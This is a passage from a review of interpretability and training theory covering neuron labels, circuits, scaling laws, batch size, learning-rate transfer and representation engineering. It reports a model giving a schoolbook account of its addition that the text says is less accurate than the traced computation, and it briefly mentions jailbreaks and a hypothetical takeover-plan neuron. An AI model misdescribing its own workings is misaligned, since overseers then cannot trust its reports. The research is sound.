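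Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the rough size of the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a less accurate account of the computation than the graph.

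The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs do not show why the model attended where it did, because the researchers fixed attention in advance, and they do not explain the corrections either. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so to claim that the model always finds capitals this way, a researcher has to collect many graphs and show that they agree.

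### The argument that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI labelling project, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

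Cammarata begins with the neuron for cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* cites as further evidence that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the property they share.

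Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition in a circuit. In *Zoom In*, he and Olah described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as though it were stored there for later use. When he re-examined the circuit, he found no later neuron that recovers the car feature from those neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's strongest experiment is on the same image network, InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated things together, but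 the neurons in his small versions had broader meanings instead, such as one neuron for all cars. Larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit counts each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

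He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were arbitrary. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network instead groups things because they are unrelated and so seldom interfere with one another. The two hypotheses predict different histories for a neuron, so researchers can test them by saving copies of a network during training.

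Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs only because the observer hasn't seen what the inputs share. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi, describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found words beginning with "pr". He also suggests that a whole network may be easier to understand than the few parts people care about most, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

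### What the percentages count

Many readers compared the 2023 figure of 1.7% with the 2026 figure of 90%. thezvi objects that the two are not directly comparable. The networks and the standards both differ. In 2023, a written description had to predict a neuron's activations on new text. In the 2026 audit, the standard was whether a neuron pole has one main job, judging by what activates it.

| Source | Network | What counts | Share |
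|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Description scores above 0.7 at predicting activations | 1.7% of neurons |
| Hindustan Times on Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | Roughly 90% of neuron poles |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Retrained InceptionV1, last layer | Easily interpretable | 99–100% of neurons |

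The two GPT-2 XL figures are the fairest to compare because they describe the same network. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rise must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, but the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

Counting poles also makes the result look better than it is. If a neuron detects legal language when positive and recipes when negative, it counts as two successes because each pole detects one thing, but someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

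Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on where he sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to voyages in general and other technology of the period. In small samples of only strong activations, about 97% of neurons did not seem to be arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more than a single score, but he included a score because early readers felt lost without one.

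IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The worry is reasonable, because people who can choose any description can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable review, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. "Produced in Italy" is a useful description only if it also predicts how the neuron responds to Italian cheese and Japanese motorcycles. The V-shape description did exclude dobermanns and snail shells, which is better evidence for it than its fit to cats and cars.

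Other critics accept the labels but doubt that they explain much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda objects more specifically, in Hindustan Times, that labels do not guarantee a complete understanding. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

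Nanda's example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates a real difficulty. Neurons act in combination, and each label describes only one neuron, so a person who knows every label may still not know what the neurons do together.

### Tests of the neuron labels

Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), on 10 November 2026. It tested whether neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are sparse, describable and predictable.

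In a test of sparsity, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model raised its loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where its meaning is also easiest to describe. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small rise in loss can hide the disappearance of rare abilities.

Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later ones that used it. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping by circuit is a stricter test than asking whether the inputs look alike to a person. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

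Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. This model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because a false one would be unlikely to produce such strong activations.

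The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron strongly, and the description is right 95% of the time for both kinds of passage. Of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the neuron, and the description correctly predicts 95 of them. It also wrongly predicts activation for 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of its predictions of activation are correct. Random text is also an easy comparison, because passages about Trump are harder to tell from passages about other presidents than from random text.

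testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes harder ones: gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. An explanation, the post suggests, should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

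The closest thing to an independent check is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which appeared two weeks after the companion paper. It studied both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, even though the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

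This supports Cammarata's view but does not reproduce his 90% figure. A neuron could pass the test even if it added unrelated concepts at different times. Shone and Dunlap also confirmed an older difficulty, as they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons did, however, generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they use neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

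### Circuits that fail on new inputs

Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than giving a label, because a circuit is supposed to explain behaviour. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) looked for the circuit that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, uses to answer multiple-choice questions after it has worked out which option is right. Standard methods worked at this size, and the researchers found a small set of components that produce the correct letter. Some of these seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item", and to use this to find its letter. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the components did.

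Other circuits change when the prompts are reworded. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly ran a popular method that estimates how much each connection in a network matters to a task. They drew new samples of prompts, paraphrased the prompts, and varied the method's settings, and the resulting circuits often differed substantially. If two sets of prompts ask for the same thing but produce different circuits, either the network handles them differently or the method is picking up chance features of the sample, and a researcher can't tell which from a single run.

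*Certified Circuits* (2026) partly solves this problem. It runs an existing search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components whose selection provably would not change if a limited number of examples were added or removed. Hadad and colleagues' method instead protects against small changes to an image. Neither guarantee covers entirely new kinds of input, and a circuit can be stable even if no one knows what its parts mean.

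### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a given task did not need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

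One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A person can follow every step. Researchers tested the circuit by removing the rest of the model, and it still did the task. When they removed the circuit instead, the model failed.

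Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models offered a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also chose simple tasks, so the results are good evidence that a trained network can contain circuits people understand completely, but much weaker evidence about the networks that companies train without requiring sparsity.

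### Understanding measured by proof length

Disputes over what counts as "one main job" or a "satisfying" graph would matter less if researchers could measure understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) propose measuring it by the length of a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every possible input proves this without any understanding, but the proof is extremely long. Someone who knows how the network works can group inputs together and prove the result in far fewer steps.

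They tested the idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The networks work mainly by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. Very roughly, a proof that uses this can check how the network handles each possible largest number paired with each smaller one, a few thousand pairs in all, and then put an upper limit on the total effect of everything else.

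Across 151 trained networks and 102 ways of constructing proofs of their accuracy, shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A vague or mistaken explanation could still give a short proof, but that proof would guarantee only low accuracy. Judging an explanation by its proof's length and guaranteed accuracy is stricter than checking whether a label fits, because choosing a more flexible description can't improve the guarantee.

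The main obstacle was noise, the many small effects in a trained network that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift the result in the wrong direction. For example, 1,000 such effects, each at most 0.01 in size, typically add up to about 0.3 when their directions are random, but in the worst case they add up to 10. So an explanation can be correct in every important respect and still give a weak guarantee. A large language model would have vastly more of these effects, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for one.

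### Labels written by AI systems

All plans to label a large network rely on AI systems to do most of the labeling. At one neuron a minute and 40 hours a week, a person would need more than three and a half years to label the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. Researchers have already used language models to describe all of them. On the researchers' own automated measure, the machine descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human descriptions of a sample of the neurons.

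One model can write a description of a neuron and another can test it without circularity, because the test compares predictions with the neuron's real activations, which neither model controls. A false description will therefore usually fail. The greater danger is that both models miss the same thing. The automated description of the "John" neuron covered only what activates it and did not mention John, though a person could see the connection by looking at the neuron's output.

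Whether such labels count as human understanding depends on what people can do with them. A person who reads that a neuron responds to "pr", even in encoded web addresses, can understand this immediately and test it with a new address. They understand it as well as a chemist understands a melting point measured by a machine. But accurate labels for every neuron do not by themselves explain why a model gave a particular answer. Someone also has to select the few neurons that mattered and trace how they affected one another. AI systems can do this too, and a person can check the explanation by changing those neurons and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. People have no comparable check for a claim about everything the model might do, so they would have to trust the system that made the claim.

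## The case for aggregate laws of training

Before a large network's neurons have learned anything that people could label, engineers must choose how big to make the network, how much text to train it on and how far each training step should move the weights. A bad choice can waste months of computation. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory that could guide such choices is already emerging. This theory, learning mechanics, would predict coarse quantities such as the average loss.

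Proponents of aggregate laws want numerical predictions that an experiment can refute. They prefer accuracy about typical networks to guarantees about every possible network. The proofs that circuits are hard to find concern worst cases, so they don't rule out such a theory. Proponents also think the theory should leave some things out, because a complete description of a network would be as large as the network itself.

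Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

1. People can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. When each layer only multiplies and adds, for example, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simpler patterns first too.
2. Networks become easier to describe in the limit of infinite size, as gases do. With infinitely many neurons in a layer, researchers can describe the whole population and ignore each neuron.
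3. Some aggregate quantities follow simple empirical laws.
4. Researchers can work out how certain hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, affect the result.
5. Networks with different designs and data often behave alike and form similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

Scaling laws, the edge of stability, the critical batch size and maximal update parameterization are the results most ready for testing. Each connects something people can measure with a setting they can choose.

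### Scaling laws and the computing budget

A scaling law predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022, using more than 400 language models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. It has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, since even a perfect model could not be certain of the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data.

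Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. Their result was

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a computing budget fixes the product of N and D. Here are three ways to spend about 5.9 × 10²³ operations:

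| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The 70-billion-parameter model does best. Its loss corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With a well-chosen split between parameters and tokens, a little over half the compute budget would be enough to match the 280-billion-parameter model. The optimum for the full budget is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

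Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and a similar training budget.

Chinchilla also corrected an earlier scaling law. Fits from 2020 had implied that training data should grow only as the 0.27 power of the compute budget, so a budget 1,000 times larger would need about 6.5 times as much text. The formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 29 times as much. The 2020 fits also described smooth curves, so a smooth fit doesn't guarantee that a scaling law gives the right amount of data.

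Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants were wrong as well. Their formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods agreed with the 20 they used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to fitting software that stopped too early. The same fault had produced margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have required more than 600,000 training runs. By the corrected formula, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who used 70 tokens per parameter would have wasted only about 15% of the computation, because loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and tokens.

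Later checks mostly support the advice about splitting a compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters, which matters because the published counts do not match the published architectures. The best ratio of tokens to parameters still depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which this ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

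Forecasts of the loss itself are less reliable. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit to the Chinchilla data, which uses only 217 smaller runs and measures errors differently. It estimates the unavoidable loss at 1.905 instead of 1.817. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, it predicts a loss of about 2.02, compared with 1.97 from the formula above. This gap is more than twice the difference between the best and worst rows of the table. With 1,000 times more computation, one fit makes the model about 34 times larger and the other about 50 times. If the smaller figure is right, a developer who followed the larger one would waste only about 5% of the computation.

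### The edge of stability

If the learning rate is too high, training can move the weights further and further from a good solution. Consider a single weight x whose loss is ½λx², a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The number λ is the curvature, and a larger λ means steeper sides. The gradient is λx, so one step with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires a curvature below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. If the curvature is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the bowl but lands closer to the bottom. If the curvature is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the bottom as it started.

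A large network's loss curves by different amounts as its weights move in different directions. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, so it is the first to exceed 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that traditional theory assumes sharpness stays below this limit during successful training, which ensures that every step lowers the loss.

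Real networks do not meet this condition. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. Sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, only impractically small learning rates avoided this behaviour.

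Adding a second weight illustrates why training does not blow up. Suppose the loss is ½yx², so that y is the curvature in the direction of x. The gradient for y is ½x², so gradient descent lowers y whenever x is not zero. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.01, y starts at 210 and x starts at 1. At first the jumps in x grow by about 10% a step, and each step lowers y by only about 0.005. Once x is about 14 away from zero, each step lowers y by about 1. The growing jumps soon push y below 200, where the curvature is low enough for the jumps to shrink.

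In a full network, something keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so it hovers near the limit. Simon and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues with a general account of this mechanism in 2022, and also describe 2025 work by Cohen and colleagues, who averaged out the jumps. The resulting path is ordinary smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, whose strength depends partly on the learning rate. The predicted paths closely match experiments on realistic networks.

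An engineer who doubles the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 can expect sharpness to settle near 100 instead of 200. This prediction holds only if sharpness would otherwise rise that far. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only when it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate leaves room for the rise.

How this helps engineers is less clear. Flatter solutions sometimes do better on new data, but Simon and colleagues list the reason as an open question, and nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. So far, studying the edge of stability has improved people's understanding of training more than it has reduced the computation they need.

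The clearest results also come from conditions that large language models do not meet. These models are trained with gradients estimated from samples of examples, usually using Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The 2021 experiments gave hints that something similar happens when training uses samples, though sharpness is not the central quantity there. New theory still starts from the simpler case of full-batch training, which uses every example at each step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from the relation between consecutive steps and illustrates the behaviour with a three-layer network trained this way.

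### The critical batch size

Each training step uses a sample of examples called a batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, and a company can divide it among many chips, so the run needs fewer steps and finishes sooner. Once the gradient is accurate enough, though, adding more examples to the batch helps little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to predict where this happens. They measure the gradient noise scale, which in its simplified form is

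B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|².

Here |G| is the length of the average gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights. For a network with one weight, an average gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3 between examples, the noise scale is 9/0.01 = 900. With a batch of 900 examples, the typical random error in the estimated gradient is 3/√900 = 0.1, which is as large as the average gradient itself.

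The full version, B_noise, also takes account of the curvature in each direction. If the learning rate is the best one for the batch size B, the improvement in loss from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfect gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale gets half of it. Doubling a much smaller batch nearly doubles the progress per step, while doubling a much larger one achieves almost nothing.

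Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach a given loss with enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest number of examples that could reach it with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Suppose the minimums are 10,000 steps and 10 million examples, which makes the critical batch size 1,000:

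| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by more than four-fifths and not quite doubles the number of examples used. Increasing it again to 10,000 cuts the remaining steps by less than half and uses more than five times as many examples. The best batch size depends on how much the developer would pay to finish early, which the formula does not determine.

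McCandlish and colleagues compared predicted and measured batch sizes on tasks that included image recognition, text prediction and video games. The critical batch size ranged from 20, for a network that reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million for the game Dota 2. The noise scale usually matched the measured size in order of magnitude, and the trade-off curve fitted most runs well. Measuring the critical size was impractical for the full five-player version of Dota 2, so they used an existing system's batch size as a lower bound. The critical size also grew during training, typically tenfold or more.

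An estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude is useful when the possible values span six orders of magnitude, but that is a wide margin for someone paying for the run. McCandlish and colleagues also list several assumptions that real training violates. For example, the derivation covers only one training step ahead, and the simplified noise scale incorrectly treats curvature as equal in every direction.

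The Allen Institute for AI's *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) questions whether the noise scale is a reliable substitute for the critical batch size, and measures the critical batch size directly. In language models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it started small, grew quickly and then levelled off during training. The researchers therefore began training with small batches and enlarged them as the critical batch size grew. Trained this way, OLMo 1B reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, using 43% fewer steps.

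*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the simplified noise scale can be orders of magnitude below the measured value and can even follow a different trend. The practical gain doesn't depend on that estimate. OLMo 1B needed fewer steps because a critical batch size exists and grows during training, and researchers can find it by experiment.

Researchers have also not settled what the critical batch size depends on. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to depend mainly on the network's loss, with little further effect from model size. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements, supports this for the noise scale itself, which was roughly the same across model sizes at equal loss. The paper suggests that measurements on small models could guide the settings of large ones.

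*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) instead uses a formula from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the total amount of training data. For D training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, or about 390,000 for a run on 1 billion tokens. The 2025 paper subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two, which gives 262,144.

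The loss and data accounts can predict different critical batch sizes. A larger model trained on the same text usually reaches a lower loss, so it should tolerate a larger batch if the critical size depends on loss, but not if it depends on the amount of data. Until someone settles this, a developer has good reason to measure the critical size on a small run and leave a margin, as the 2025 researchers did.

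Changing the batch size may also require changing the learning rate. In plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of the weights almost unchanged. For Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times larger needs twice the learning rate. *OpenGNS* recovered this relation for two of its model types. However, *Supercharging Olmo-core* warns that knowing the critical batch size is not enough to determine exactly how much to change Adam's learning rate at that size.

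### Maximal update parameterization

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by training the same network many times with different values. This takes too much compute for a very large network, and the best value for a small network often works poorly in a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, widened the layers of a simple image network from 256 neurons to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The small network's best rate gave very bad results in the large one, or made its training diverge.

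Their explanation works on a network with one input x, a middle layer of n neurons and one output:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x.

U holds the weights into the middle layer and V the weights out of it. In the standard set-up, for a middle layer of width n, the U weights start at a typical size of 1 and the V weights at 1/√n, all with random signs. The n products then partly cancel when added, so the output has a reasonable size at any width.

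Training removes this cancellation. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V, where θ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The output therefore changes by θ(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)x. Squares are never negative, so the sum grows with width and is about n. The change is about 256θx in a network of width 256 and 8,192θx in one of width 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrower network is far too high for the wider one.

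Maximal update parameterization, or μP, adjusts each layer to cancel this effect. It divides the learning rate for V by n, so the change above becomes about θx. It also starts the V weights at a typical size of 1/n and multiplies the learning rate for U by n. The step in U then changes the output by nθ(V₁² + … + Vₙ²)x, which is nθ × n × 1/n² × x, or θx, so both layers contribute equally at any width.

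Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not have the same effect. Some parts, such as the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, change by the same amount per step at any width, so a lower rate would leave them almost untrained.

With Adam, μP makes the learning rate of the middle layers inversely proportional to width. If an engineer finds that a base rate of 0.01 works best at width 256, the middle layers at width 4,096 get a rate of 0.01/16, or about 0.0006. The engineer can keep the same base rate at both widths.

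Yang and colleagues used this to tune a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for good settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and copied them to the large model. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The tuned model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a version they trained with the original settings. It performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

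The comparison is not entirely clean because the version with the original settings mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions. The μP model also used higher-precision arithmetic because it kept diverging at the usual precision. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, with worked examples in the prompt, the μP model scored 74.7% and the other version 77.1%. A second experiment avoids some of these problems. With μP, settings from a 13-million-parameter model lowered the loss of the 350-million-parameter BERT-large from 1.731 to 1.683, while copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

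Settings such as dropout and weight decay, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, do not transfer because they depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Transfer between networks with different numbers of layers worked for only one of the two common transformer designs tested.

Yang and colleagues also infer that the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the network's behaviour does. A small network can be wide enough to share a large one's best learning rate and still perform worse. They call the learning rate a "macroscopic" variable and leave the reason for this difference to later work.

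Theorists have begun to explain why learning rates transfer under μP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that they do in networks whose layers only multiply and add. It is still unclear why the transfer works in ordinary networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that μP transfers learning rates well even though the assumptions behind it do not hold. For example, the theory leaves out warm-up, the usual practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it, yet in the paper's experiments learning rates transferred well only with warm-up.

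Two further results limit what developers can expect from μP. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have studied it in standard transformers of up to 10 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust the weight decay. Developers can still use μP to narrow the search with small models, but should check the chosen value at one or two intermediate sizes before starting the largest run.

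### Replies to the claim that no theory is possible

Sceptics say that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found one by now. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well for only a short time, that far more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also stress that the experiments are cheap and quick. All four of these results took their present form between 2018 and 2022, which gives their reply some support.

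Another objection is that theorists understand only toy networks, which are nothing like a modern language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they say people can use a theory of one part without it. μP is a good example, because it allowed engineers to choose a learning rate for a model with billions of parameters even though nobody could explain how the trained model would write a sentence.

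Some critics would rather have a theory of data than a theory of training, because networks learn their structure from data. Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. Others ask why people should work on a theory if AI systems will soon understand themselves. The reply is that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in the research, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. The prediction about human experts is the least certain of these claims, but the need for oversight does not depend on it.

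Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network holds too many irregular facts to summarise. All four results are compatible with this argument, because aggregate laws can succeed whether or not anyone can understand the network's contents. For example, a model might learn a million unrelated facts, each at its own moment in training. Each fact would lower the average loss by a tiny amount, so the loss would fall along a smooth curve that a simple formula could fit. The formula would predict next week's loss accurately without containing any of the facts.

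Simon and colleagues concede that nobody can yet predict the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the design of the network. Researchers have to train many models to find out whether an exponent is 0.25 or 0.35, and they may have to do it again after changing the data, the architecture or the training method. For now, a developer who applies a scaling law outside the measured range is relying on the trend to continue.

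They also acknowledge that most aggregate quantities follow no simple, general law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right variable. The successful cases are therefore a selected group, and they do not make it likely that the next quantity someone cares about, such as how often a model deceives its users, will follow a law too. Even a precise law for loss does not predict which abilities a model will gain.

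Finally, Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, since it describes networks in terms of loss and curvature rather than concepts such as "dog" or "cat". They leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, but hope to give its assumptions a firmer theoretical basis. For example, mechanistic interpretability assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and they want to derive from the data and the training process when this is true.

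## The case for describing representations by their geometry

Representation engineers already read or change properties such as honesty without tracing the underlying circuits. They do this using the directions that Simon and colleagues hope to derive from training.

### Starting from the top

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach using a distinction from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view is that thinking comes from connections between individual neurons, so scientists should study circuits, while the Hopfieldian view is that it comes from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, so they should study those patterns. Zou and colleagues think the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with more complex phenomena, and they regard mechanistic interpretability as that view's counterpart in AI.

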